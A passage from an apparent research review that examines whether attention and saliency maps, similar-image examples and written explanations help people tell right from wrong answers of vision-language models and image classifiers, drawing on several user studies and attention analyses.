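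Knowing where an error is likely should help in some tasks. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlights on AI-written code with 30 programmers. They finished faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts that a trained predictor had picked as most likely to be changed. Highlighting the parts to which the code-writing model had given the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. As with the error maps, the useful signal came from a separate model trained on mistakes. But a programmer has to find the faulty line to fix it, while someone judging a one-word answer about a hydrant has nothing to fix in the image and only needs to know whether to believe the answer.

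An experiment could separate the two possibilities by giving every group the same attention maps and the same failure predictor. One group would see the error map, another would see the failure probability as a number, and a third would see an error map with the right brightness in the wrong place. If the first group did no better than the other two, the benefit would come from the warning, and designers could leave out the error map. Until then, the simpler explanation of the 2021 gain is that users picked up part of a warning that the failure probability could have given them in full.

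## Whether attention separates right from wrong answers in current vision-language models

The user studies so far tested small models built before 2022. Current vision-language models are much larger and write free-form answers, one word or piece of a word at a time. If their attention went to the relevant region of the image mainly when their answers were right, their attention maps could help people, even though the older models' maps mostly didn't.

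Researchers have tested this on models but not yet on people. In the open models they examined, attention often covered the relevant evidence even when the answer was wrong. How sharply attention was focused told almost nothing about whether an answer was right, although a trained network could extract some information from the full set of attention weights. These models came out between 2023 and 2025, so newer ones may differ.

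### How to draw a map from a vision-language model

LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides an image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers in the same format it uses for a piece of a word, and puts these 576 image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question. To produce each token of its answer, the model passes the sequence through 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and each head puts its own weights on all the earlier tokens. One answer token therefore has 1,024 possible attention maps, and a ten-token answer has 10,240.

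To get a single heatmap, someone has to combine them, usually by averaging. Write $a^{(l,h)}_{t,s}$ for the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on patch $s$ while the model produces answer token $t$. The average over $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $T$ answer tokens is

$$m_s = \frac{1}{LHT}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} a^{(l,h)}_{t,s}$$

If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on a hydrant and 0.1 on the wall behind it, and another head does the reverse, the average is 0.5 on each, which describes neither head. Averaging over tokens also counts the weights for "is" as much as the weights for "red" in the answer "The hydrant is red".

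An attention map drawn over an image leaves out the weights on the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that a text token gets more attention than an image token at every depth of LLaVA-1.5, although the gap narrows in the deeper layers. Programs that draw these maps normally rescale the image weights to fill the color range, so two maps could look identical even if the image received half of all the attention for one answer and a twentieth for the other.

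Some tokens also receive a lot of attention weight but have little to do with the answer. Researchers call them attention sinks, and the first token of the sequence is a common one. Within images, Liu and colleagues found isolated bright patches far from the evidence, which they attribute to textures or edges that resemble those of the real evidence. To remove these patches, they replace any patch more than ten times as bright as each of its neighbors with the neighbors' average, then blur the result.

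The choice of layers makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues compared attention with boxes people drew around the evidence for each answer. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a random patch inside the box gets more attention than a random patch outside it, so random attention would score 50%.

| Model | Early half of layers | All layers | Late half of layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
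| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.4% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 51.3% | 57.0% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.5% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 55.4% | 61.8% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

For the larger Qwen model, a map from the early layers is barely better than chance at finding the evidence, while a map from the selected layers is fairly good. The selected layers are the 10% of layers whose weights best matched the human boxes on about 100 practice examples. This is a sensible way to find evidence, but a designer who chose layers this way would be selecting maps that look right to people. The trained maps in the 2021 study also looked right to people, whether the answer was right or wrong.

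Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, avoid attention weights altogether. They first find the parts of the answer that depend on the image, by comparing each token's probability with the real image and with a completely blurred one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{image}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred image})$$

Both probabilities also take the question and the earlier answer tokens as given. If "red" has a probability of 0.9 with the photograph and 0.1 without it, the natural logarithms differ by about 2.2. If "is" has 0.99 and 0.98, they differ by only 0.01, and the method ignores that token. A program then searches for a small region of the image that makes the chosen tokens unlikely when blurred and likely again when restored. The result is one saliency map for the whole answer.

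This test also identifies answers that hardly depend on the image, for which a map would be pointless. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that a common vision encoder confuses, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in a quarter of cases. Xing and colleagues excluded from their later analysis any question on which at least one of their three models hardly used the image, but someone using a model wouldn't know which answers to exclude. The exclusions left between 34% and 47% of each of their three main question sets.

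The two methods give very different results for LLaVA-1.5. Its four best attention layers scored 92% against the human boxes, on the same examples Liu and colleagues used to choose them. But when Xing and colleagues compared their saliency maps for this model with the maps Das and colleagues collected from people, the rank correlation was −0.20.

Part of the difference must come from the questions, since Liu and colleagues' are about reading text in an image, where the evidence is often a single line, while the human maps are for everyday questions about photographs. The methods also measure different things, because a patch can get a lot of attention without affecting the answer much. The negative correlation is still odd, because even a map that just highlights the center of the image correlates positively with the human maps. It may partly be an artifact, since the mask in Xing and colleagues'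 formula is close to zero where a pixel matters, and they don't say whether they reversed it for this comparison.

### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

Liu and colleagues then sorted the answers into right and wrong. In both groups, the deeper layers of the models they plotted gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the image. They call this "seeing but not believing". In one of their examples, a model attended to the right part of a picture but connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text. In other examples, the model gave only part of the answer or refused to answer. A refusal is less dangerous than a false statement, because the user knows there is no answer to rely on.

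Users most need to know whether attention differs between right and wrong answers. If evidence got eight times as much attention as background when the model was right and five times as much when it was wrong, attention would favor the evidence in both cases, but the difference would still be a useful warning. Liu and colleagues plot average curves for right and wrong answers, which show that a model can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly. Averages can't show how often a viewer could tell from a single map whether an answer is right. Viewers couldn't do this in the 2021 study, where the gap in average relevance was only 0.01.

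However, attention can help the model itself answer correctly. Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of the image that got little attention and asked the question again. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For the larger Qwen model, it rose from 69.3% to 75.8%.

Two details weaken the evidence that the models had found the answer but failed to use it. Extracting attention from four of the eight models took too much memory, so the experimenters used maps from the smaller Qwen model for them. One of these four had the largest gain, 11.1 points. The second attempt also added an instruction to use only words from the picture, which could by itself raise the score on questions about reading text. The experimenters tested an instruction to focus on the relevant evidence, which hardly helped, but it was worded differently.

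Even so, the maps evidently contain information about where to look. This is useful to a program that rereads the image, and perhaps to a person checking the total on a long receipt, but neither can tell from it whether the model's first answer was right.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, studied a kind of error that is particularly hard to catch with an attention map. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five commercial models to count. All five models answered every question correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers were the familiar number. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly 2.12% of the time.

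Vo and colleagues looked for the source of the error in a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained simple classifiers to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using the model's internal activations. A classifier using the output of the vision encoder, which first processes the image, was right 95.26% of the time, and one using the last layer of the language part was right 89.08% of the time. But the model's own answers were right only 49.71% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

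The information about the fifth leg was therefore present almost to the end, but the model still gave the answer that is true of ordinary animals. Vo and colleagues also report that models fail even when they attend to the correct region. A map that covers the legs would make "four" look well supported, and the viewer would have to count the legs to notice the error, which doesn't require the map. The commercial models in this study date from 2025, and later ones may count better, but the same problem arises whenever a model attends to the right region and answers according to what is typical instead of what the image shows.

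A map is more helpful when the model attends to the wrong part of the image. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, a model answered that a flower was yellow, and the map showed that it had attended to the pistil in the middle instead of the petals. But a user doesn't know in advance which kind of error to expect.

### Whether sharp attention means a right answer

People may also judge a map by how focused it looks, as Alipour warned. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether focus is related to correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

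For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, and rescaled the weights on the image to add up to one. They measured focus in two ways. One was entropy:

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

With four patches, the entropy would be 0 if all the weight were on one patch and about 1.39, the maximum, if the weight were spread evenly. The other measure was the number of separate bright regions.

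Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of regions (−0.034 to 0.036). Unlike many of the null results from user studies, this one is precise enough to rule out a useful linear relationship. If half of the answers were right and entropy followed a bell curve among both right and wrong answers, even a correlation of 0.047 would let someone who knew the entropy predict correctness only about 52% of the time.

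Sharpness was just as useless within a single type of question. This needed checking because a correlation of zero across different types could hide relationships that cancel out. Mann and colleagues suggest that scattered attention is normal for a question about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy, but not for a question about one object, and a user who knows the question could allow for this. On a test that asks only whether an object is present, the chance that a random right answer had sharper attention than a random wrong one was about 0.50 for all three models. The table gives the same measure for other signals on this test.

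| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Attention contains some information about errors, but in a form that people can't easily see. Mann and colleagues trained a network on LLaVA-1.5's maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 weights per question, and it reached 0.725 on the same measure. If the scores follow bell curves and half the answers are right, that means correctly predicting whether an answer is right about 66% of the time. In the 2018 experiment, a program also learned more from the Grad-CAM maps than workers did. People viewing LLaVA-1.5's maps would be at a further disadvantage because they would normally see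 one averaged map instead of 32 layers.

It isn't clear what the network learned. The pattern of weights may indicate whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no", for instance, and the model may be wrong more often when it answers "yes". A network could use this to predict errors even if nothing in the map showed that the model had misread the image.

Mann and colleagues recommend replacing heatmaps with classifiers that use the model's internal state. The high scores in the table support that for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on questions about whether an object is present. On more ordinary questions, the advantage is less consistent. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the later version of the VQA dataset, the model's own confidence scored 0.892 and the classifier 0.795. Showing users that confidence as a percentage might therefore warn them better there than a map or a classifier would. However, Mann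 and colleagues didn't show any of these signals to people.

In one of their examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was concentrated on the dog, with lower entropy than for about 85% of the other questions, but it wrongly answered "no". The model gave that answer a probability of only 0.546. Seeing that number would have given a user reason to doubt the answer, while seeing the attention map would have reassured them.

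In a counting example, LLaVA-1.5 answered "four" with a probability of 0.92 for an image of three baseball players, while its attention formed three separate spots. A viewer could have noticed the error by comparing the number of spots with the answer, although counting the players would also have revealed it.

The study never checks whether the bright region is the relevant one, although the assumption it states and tests is about attention to the relevant region. A sharp map of the wrong object therefore counts the same as a sharp map of the right one. The 3,090 questions also appear to leave out VQAv2, since the other question sets (1,000, 90 and 2,000) add up to exactly that number. For PaliGemma, the best combination of attention features accounted for 8% of the variation in correctness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. That isn't negligible, but it may be partly due to overfitting,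 because a classifier trained on attention features for this model was right only 55% of the time.

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that got the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting information from the image even though its sharpness doesn't predict errors. This is plausible, but they don't report how much accuracy falls when a random 30% of patches is hidden, so it is hard to tell how much more the attended patches mattered than others.

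### Right answers with attention elsewhere

A map could also be useful by showing that a right answer was a lucky guess. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis*, looked for such cases using questions with 2 to 20 images, only one of which contains the answer. They define attention accuracy as the share of correctly answered questions for which that image gets the most attention in the last layers. In one example, a model answered a counting question correctly, but its attention was on the wrong image and its written reasoning was wrong too.

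| Model | Attention accuracy, easy questions | Attention accuracy, hard questions | Answer accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 99.6% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| InternVL2, 8 billion | 96.0% | 72.8% | 74.6% |

These results are more favorable to attention than Mann and colleagues', but the task was easier, because picking one image out of several takes much less precision than finding the right region within a photograph. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, since Wang and colleagues tried several ways of combining the last layers and reported the highest score for each model.

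The table gives attention accuracy only for right answers, so it can't show whether attention separates right answers from wrong ones. It can be used to work out how many wrong answers attention would have to catch to be useful. InternVL2 answered about 394 of the 528 hard questions correctly, and for about 107 of these its attention was mainly on the wrong image. A user who rejected every answer whose attention was on the wrong image would lose those 107 right answers. This rule would be better than accepting every answer only if it also caught more than 107 of the 134 wrong answers, or about 80%. For Qwen2-VL, the rule would reject only about 22 right answers, so catching a third of its 70 wrong answers would be enough.

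Wang and colleagues intend the measure mainly as a guide for training and comparing models, and it may work well for that. Qwen2-VL had both the highest attention accuracy and the highest answer accuracy. But a measure can rank models correctly without identifying which of a model's answers are wrong.

Xing and colleagues found a similar mismatch within single images. They took 100 random questions and judged whether each answer was right and whether the highlighted region matched human intuition. Three models tended to answer questions about the whole scene correctly, with sensible maps, but often failed questions about spatial relations and reasoning even when the maps looked sensible. One model, Cambrian, counted well even though its maps often highlighted regions a person wouldn't have chosen. A viewer who trusted only sensible maps would reject many of its correct counts. The judgments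 were subjective, and 100 questions across five types are too few for reliable rates. Still, the results suggest that the meaning of a strange-looking map depends on both the model and the question.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating what attention weights mean before current vision-language models existed. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights in text models often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that drastically changing the weights could leave a model's output nearly the same. If two different maps are compatible with the same answer, it is hard to argue that either one is the reason for it.

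Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that changing the attention weights of a trained model separately for each example was too easy. They instead trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention weights. The original weights helped a simpler model more than these alternatives did, which suggested that they contained real information about the task, even if they weren't the only possible explanation.

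Neither experiment tested whether attention helps a person judge an answer. Even if attention weights were a perfectly faithful explanation, the map could still cover the right region when the answer is wrong.

Developers of new map methods still mostly don't test people's performance with the maps. The evaluation of GLIMPSE, for example, measured how closely its maps match human attention, and the evaluation of Saliency-R1 had 12 volunteers rate 10 examples. Both are closer to tests of plausibility, and neither shows whether people do any task better with the maps. A new method's maps could match human attention closely for wrong answers as well as right ones, as the trained maps in the 2021 study did, and volunteers could still rate them highly.

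Xing and colleagues test faithfulness instead. They remove pixels in order of importance and measure how quickly the probability of the answer falls, then add them back and measure how quickly it rises. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, their maps scored 0.366 for removal (lower is better), compared with 0.679 for Grad-CAM, and 0.811 for restoration (higher is better), compared with 0.441. The comparison favors their method because the method searches for a map that does well on nearly the same two measures. Even a fair comparison would only show that the map identifies pixels that affect the answer. Pixels can affect a wrong answer as strongly as a right one, so a method could do well on this test even if its maps helped no one notice a mistake.

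## Whether saliency maps help people judge image classifiers

An image classifier labels a photograph without being asked a question. People have also had trouble using saliency maps to tell a classifier's right labels from its wrong ones, so the weak results so far may not be peculiar to VQA. Maps have helped much more when a classifier repeatedly relied on the wrong part of the image, such as the background.

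### The first tests of Grad-CAM on people

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two tests with crowd workers when they introduced Grad-CAM. In the first, 43 workers saw a map for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph, such as a dog beside a cat, and chose which one the map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by a finely detailed gradient picture, and 44.44% of the time with the detailed picture alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so workers with Guided Grad-CAM beat guessing by only about 11 percentage points.

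In the second test, 54 workers compared two classifiers, one of which was more accurate. They saw each classifier's map of a photograph that both had labeled correctly, and rated which classifier seemed more reliable. A score of 2 meant the more accurate one seemed clearly more reliable, and −2 meant the opposite. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the detailed picture alone.

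Workers could therefore pick out the better classifier from its maps, and Grad-CAM improved their ratings a little. But this test compared only one pair of classifiers, and the better one may have happened to produce neater maps. Every label in the test was also right, so we can't tell from it whether maps help people notice a wrong label. Neither test included the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, which later experimenters showed people.

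### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), tested whether people can tell if a classifier's label is right, which is the decision its users face. They recruited 320 people online and showed them photographs, each with the classifier's label and its confidence. Before judging each label, people read a short definition of it and saw three typical photographs. About half of them judged images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest judged images of 120 breeds of dog.

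Each person was in one of five groups and answered 30 questions that counted. One group saw only the label and confidence. The others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the label's score
- a heatmap of the most prominent object, from a program that ignores the classifier
- the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier's features rank as most similar

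| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet and lowered accuracy by about one point on dogs. The spread of individual scores implies margins of error of about 4 and 5 points, so the experiment rules out a gain of much more than 4 points on either task. These estimates are more precise than those from most of the VQA experiments. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM also did about as well as the map of the prominent object, which contains no information about the classifier.

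These accuracies depend on an unusual mixture of images. The classifier was right on a third of them and wrong on another third, and the experimenters had slightly altered the rest to make it fail. Someone who rejected every label would therefore score about 67%, higher than any of the dog groups scored.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how often people would judge labels correctly in a realistic mixture of unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, the estimate was 84.79% with confidence alone and up to 88.77% with a heatmap. Much of the apparent benefit of Grad-CAM comes from a difference of about six decisions on easy photographs with correct labels. These decisions affect the estimate heavily because three quarters of the photographs in the mixture are easy, and most of those have correct labels. The appendix reports that people accepted 92.23% of the correct labels on easy photographs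 with confidence alone and 98.02% with Grad-CAM, which matches 8 mistaken rejections in 103 decisions and 2 in 101.

On dog images in the realistic mixture, people shown heatmaps did worse than a simple rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.5. The rule scored 81.14%, and only people shown similar photographs did better, at 82.88%.

On unaltered dog photographs, people accepted 75% of right labels and 58% of wrong ones with confidence alone. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 78% and 61%. The maps seem to have made people slightly more willing to accept any label, but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

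### Why similar photographs helped with objects but not with dogs

Similar photographs help when a person can see the difference between the right category and the wrong one. In one example, the classifier labeled a bird called a bee eater as a lorikeet. A heatmap would only have highlighted the bird, but the three most similar lorikeet photographs showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so someone who knew nothing about either bird could reject the label.

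With dogs, the wrong label often belongs to a breed that looks almost the same. If the classifier mistakes a Bernese mountain dog for a Gordon setter, someone who doesn't know the breeds will see three photographs of Gordon setters as confirmation. The program makes this worse by choosing the setters that look most like the dog being classified. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown similar photographs accepted 67% of the wrong labels, compared with 58% for people shown only the classifier's confidence.

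The evidence that these explanations lower accuracy is stronger than the evidence that they raise it. Nguyen and colleagues found that similar photographs and Extremal Perturbation led to significantly lower accuracy on dogs than confidence alone. On ImageNet, similar photographs did significantly better than Grad-CAM, but their 3.64-point advantage over confidence alone has a margin of error about as large. The realistic mixture also favors similar photographs on dogs because it contains far more correct labels, which people are more likely to accept when they see these photographs.

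Grad-CAM did no better when the users were machine-learning experts. Five researchers shown Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.00% accuracy on ImageNet, while six shown similar photographs averaged 76.67%. These groups are tiny, and no expert group was shown only the classifier's confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people were more accurate when a map covered the labeled object more exactly. The correlation was at most 0.22 and in most cases close to zero. Similarly, in the 2021 VQA study, maps that matched human attention more closely were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

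### Choosing among four maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 people each. In some of the studies, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The experimenters hid category names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. With Grad-CAM, people believed 72.4% of correct predictions about bird species and 67.2% of incorrect ones. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of incorrect ones.

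In the main task, people saw four Grad-CAM maps for the same photograph, each for a different category. They tried to pick the map for the correct category and the map for the category the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

| | Picked the correct category | Picked the classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, classifier right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
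| Birds, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, classifier right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, classifier wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

The 71.2% for birds doesn't show whether the maps helped people identify the correct category or only the classifier's choice, because the two are the same when the classifier is right. When it was wrong, people could still often recognize its choice from the maps but did little better than chance at identifying the correct category. The maps therefore seem to have revealed which category the classifier favored, which doesn't help someone who can already see its label.

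Kim and colleagues compared these scores with guessing because a group without maps or labels would have had nothing to go on. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' results, theirs can't show how much a map adds to a label and a confidence score. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. This criticism mainly concerns explanations that match parts of an image to stored examples, and matters less when people choose among four heatmaps.

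Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use.

### When maps reveal a bias

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence for maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier's choice between two labels. In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs. Some groups saw maps while they studied, but nobody saw maps for the new ones. This avoids Hase and Bansal's objection that a map can give away the answer.

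The classifier in the first task was supposed to tell huskies from wolves, but it relied on whether the background was snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third task used two kinds of fox that a standard classifier often confuses. About 240 people did each task, with roughly 30 in each group. The table gives accuracy in the last round.

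| Shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map of striking regions, unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad, a map of averaged pixel gradients | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by about 21 points, and the gain was already that large after five examples. The unrelated maps didn't help, so the gain can't have come just from looking at the photographs more carefully. On leaves, SmoothGrad and two other gradient methods helped significantly, but Grad-CAM didn't. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Over all three rounds, people with Grad-CAM averaged 54% on the foxes and people without maps averaged 60%, so a large benefit from Grad-CAM is unlikely.

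Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of that part matter. If a map highlights the snow behind a husky, a person can immediately guess the classifier's rule. But if it highlights a fox's ears, the person doesn't know whether the classifier uses their shape, width or color. The researchers tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions looked between the two labels in each task. Maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike.

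This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which differ in other ways. The husky classifier followed a rule that a person can state in one sentence, but the fox classifier may not have. If it didn't, people would have had trouble learning its behavior even from an explanation of what it used. The researchers also found that more faithful maps were not more useful to people, so a method's score on automatic tests of faithfulness is a poor guide to its usefulness here.

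Selvaraju and colleagues had found a similar bias. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. Maps can thus help developers, although the researchers didn't test whether someone without maps would have found the problem as quickly.

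### Maps added to other explanations

A map might be more useful alongside an explanation of what the classifier found. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a model that first predicts named features, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then uses them to classify a skin condition. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten photographs. All saw the predicted features and could edit them to see how the model's diagnosis changed. One of the two groups also saw saliency maps.

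People with maps agreed with the model in 80.0% of cases, compared with 81.7% for people without maps (p = 0.59). Furby and colleagues conclude that the maps had no meaningful effect on this agreement, which they call alignment, but say that a larger study might find one. With about 60 diagnoses per group, the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points.

Agreement is also a poor measure of benefit. The model was right on only 70% of the photographs, so a doctor who always agreed with it would be right on 70%. Doctors with maps were right in 81.7% of cases and doctors without them in 75.0% (p = 0.09 in a one-tailed test). If the groups were equal in size, doctors with maps made 49 correct diagnoses and doctors without them made 45. This is the more encouraging of the two results, but a difference of four diagnoses is too small to establish a benefit.

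In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a similar model that recognized the cards. Players who had both maps and adjustable features did better than players who had only the features when the model was inaccurate, but slightly worse when it was accurate. These groups were also small, and the researchers don't report a test of this difference.

### Which tasks benefit, and the differences from VQA

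*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, including some on VQA. The maps helped more often when people had to judge the model or predict what it would do than when they had to classify the image with its help. They usually helped people judge or predict the model only when it was wrong, and usually helped people classify images only when it was right.

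The choice of map method made surprisingly little difference, but the results depended heavily on what the experimenters compared the maps with. Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing, so the review includes weak studies as well as strong ones. The review's main pattern still fits the experiments in this section, where people learned about a biased husky classifier from maps, but maps did little to help them decide whether a particular label was right.

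Maps seem to help most when the location of the highlighted region is enough to reveal the mistake. This can happen when the region clearly has nothing to do with the label, like the snow behind a husky, or when the wrong label belongs to a different object in the photograph. It also helps if the classifier makes the same mistake in many photographs, because people can then learn the rule from a few maps and apply it to other photographs without maps.

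These conditions are less common in VQA, where the right and wrong answers usually concern the same object, such as a hydrant that could be red or yellow. Judging such answers is more like telling two foxes apart than noticing snow. The system in the 2018 study followed patterns that people could learn, but many came from the wording of the question, which a map of the image doesn't show.

A VQA system could still have a bias like the husky classifier's. If it answered every question about an object's color with the color of the wall behind it, people might learn from a series of maps not to trust its answers about color. The husky result is a good reason to expect maps to help in that case.

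The advantage of similar photographs may not carry over to visual question answering either. A classifier's label applies to a whole category, so three photographs of lorikeets show people what lorikeets look like. But a question can be about one particular object, and photographs of three other red hydrants don't help anyone decide whether the hydrant in the picture is red.

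## Whether written explanations of visual answers do better than maps

A sentence such as "because the hydrant is red" leaves the viewer less to guess about what the system detected than a map that highlights the hydrant. Related answers, the textual aid in the 2019 guessing game, also seemed to help players more than maps did. But a system can write a convincing sentence about something it never detected. In most experiments, written explanations made people rate a system more highly or accept more of its answers, but did little to help them find its mistakes. Explanations became more useful when a second model checked them against the image.

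### Systems that received no color

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave VQA systems a known defect and tested whether written explanations would reveal it. They secretly converted some images to grayscale before the systems answered. Participants saw every image in full color, along with the question and the system's answer. Half of the 160 participants also saw the system's explanation.

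The 128 items came from two datasets, one of ordinary photographs and one of computer-generated scenes with simple objects such as cubes and cylinders. The experimenters used three systems, including the one from Park and colleagues' 2018 study, and showed participants only its text. They kept only items that a system answered correctly in color and incorrectly in grayscale, so they could attribute each error to the missing color. Each participant judged 32 items, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI recognized colors, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall.

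One question was what season a photograph showed. Given the color image, the system answered "summer" and explained that the grass was green and the trees cast shadows. It answered "fall" for the grayscale version, explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The grayscale image contained no green, so the system probably wrote the word because trees are usually green. But a participant looking at the color photograph would see green trees and could reasonably conclude that the system had detected the green too. The explanation would then suggest that the system was bad at identifying seasons, when the problem was that it had no color information.

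Another question was whether a scene had more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The system correctly found no large yellow shiny objects in the color image. Given the grayscale image, it answered "yes" and listed a large yellow shiny cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube. It may have copied "yellow" from the question. A careful reader could reject this answer without looking at the scene, since one yellow object is not more than three metal ones, but could not tell from that contradiction that the system had no color information.

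### What participants thought the systems could do

Sieker and colleagues expected people without explanations to rate all of a system's abilities lower when it got grayscale images, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. They expected people with explanations to lower their ratings mainly for color and overall competence. They also predicted that explanations would raise ratings of competence, but not of color recognition, for the grayscale items.

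The table averages the ratings over the four combinations of system and dataset.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Grayscale, answer only | Grayscale, with explanation | Color, answer only | Color, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colors | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognizes materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
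| Competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

With grayscale images, all the ratings fell sharply, whether or not people saw explanations. People rated color recognition lowest of the four abilities even when they saw only the answer, so the wrong answers revealed more than the experimenters had expected. Explanations raised the color rating by almost half a point, although the systems had received no color.

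Some of the other increases may be justified. The grayscale images still showed shapes, so a system that correctly mentioned a cylinder gave people a reason to raise their rating for shapes. The rise in color ratings is the clearest sign that explanations misled people.

The two datasets also gave different results. For the generated scenes, people without explanations rated color recognition 0.33 points below the average of the other three abilities, and people with explanations rated it 0.65 points below, so the explanations did point somewhat toward the defect. For the photographs, the gap was smaller with explanations (0.09) than without them (0.19). Color words appeared in 59 of the 64 questions about generated scenes but in only 3 of the 64 about photographs. Color mistakes are also easier to see in a generated scene, where the system might describe a yellow cylinder that isn't there,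 than in a photograph, where a guess that trees are green is usually right.

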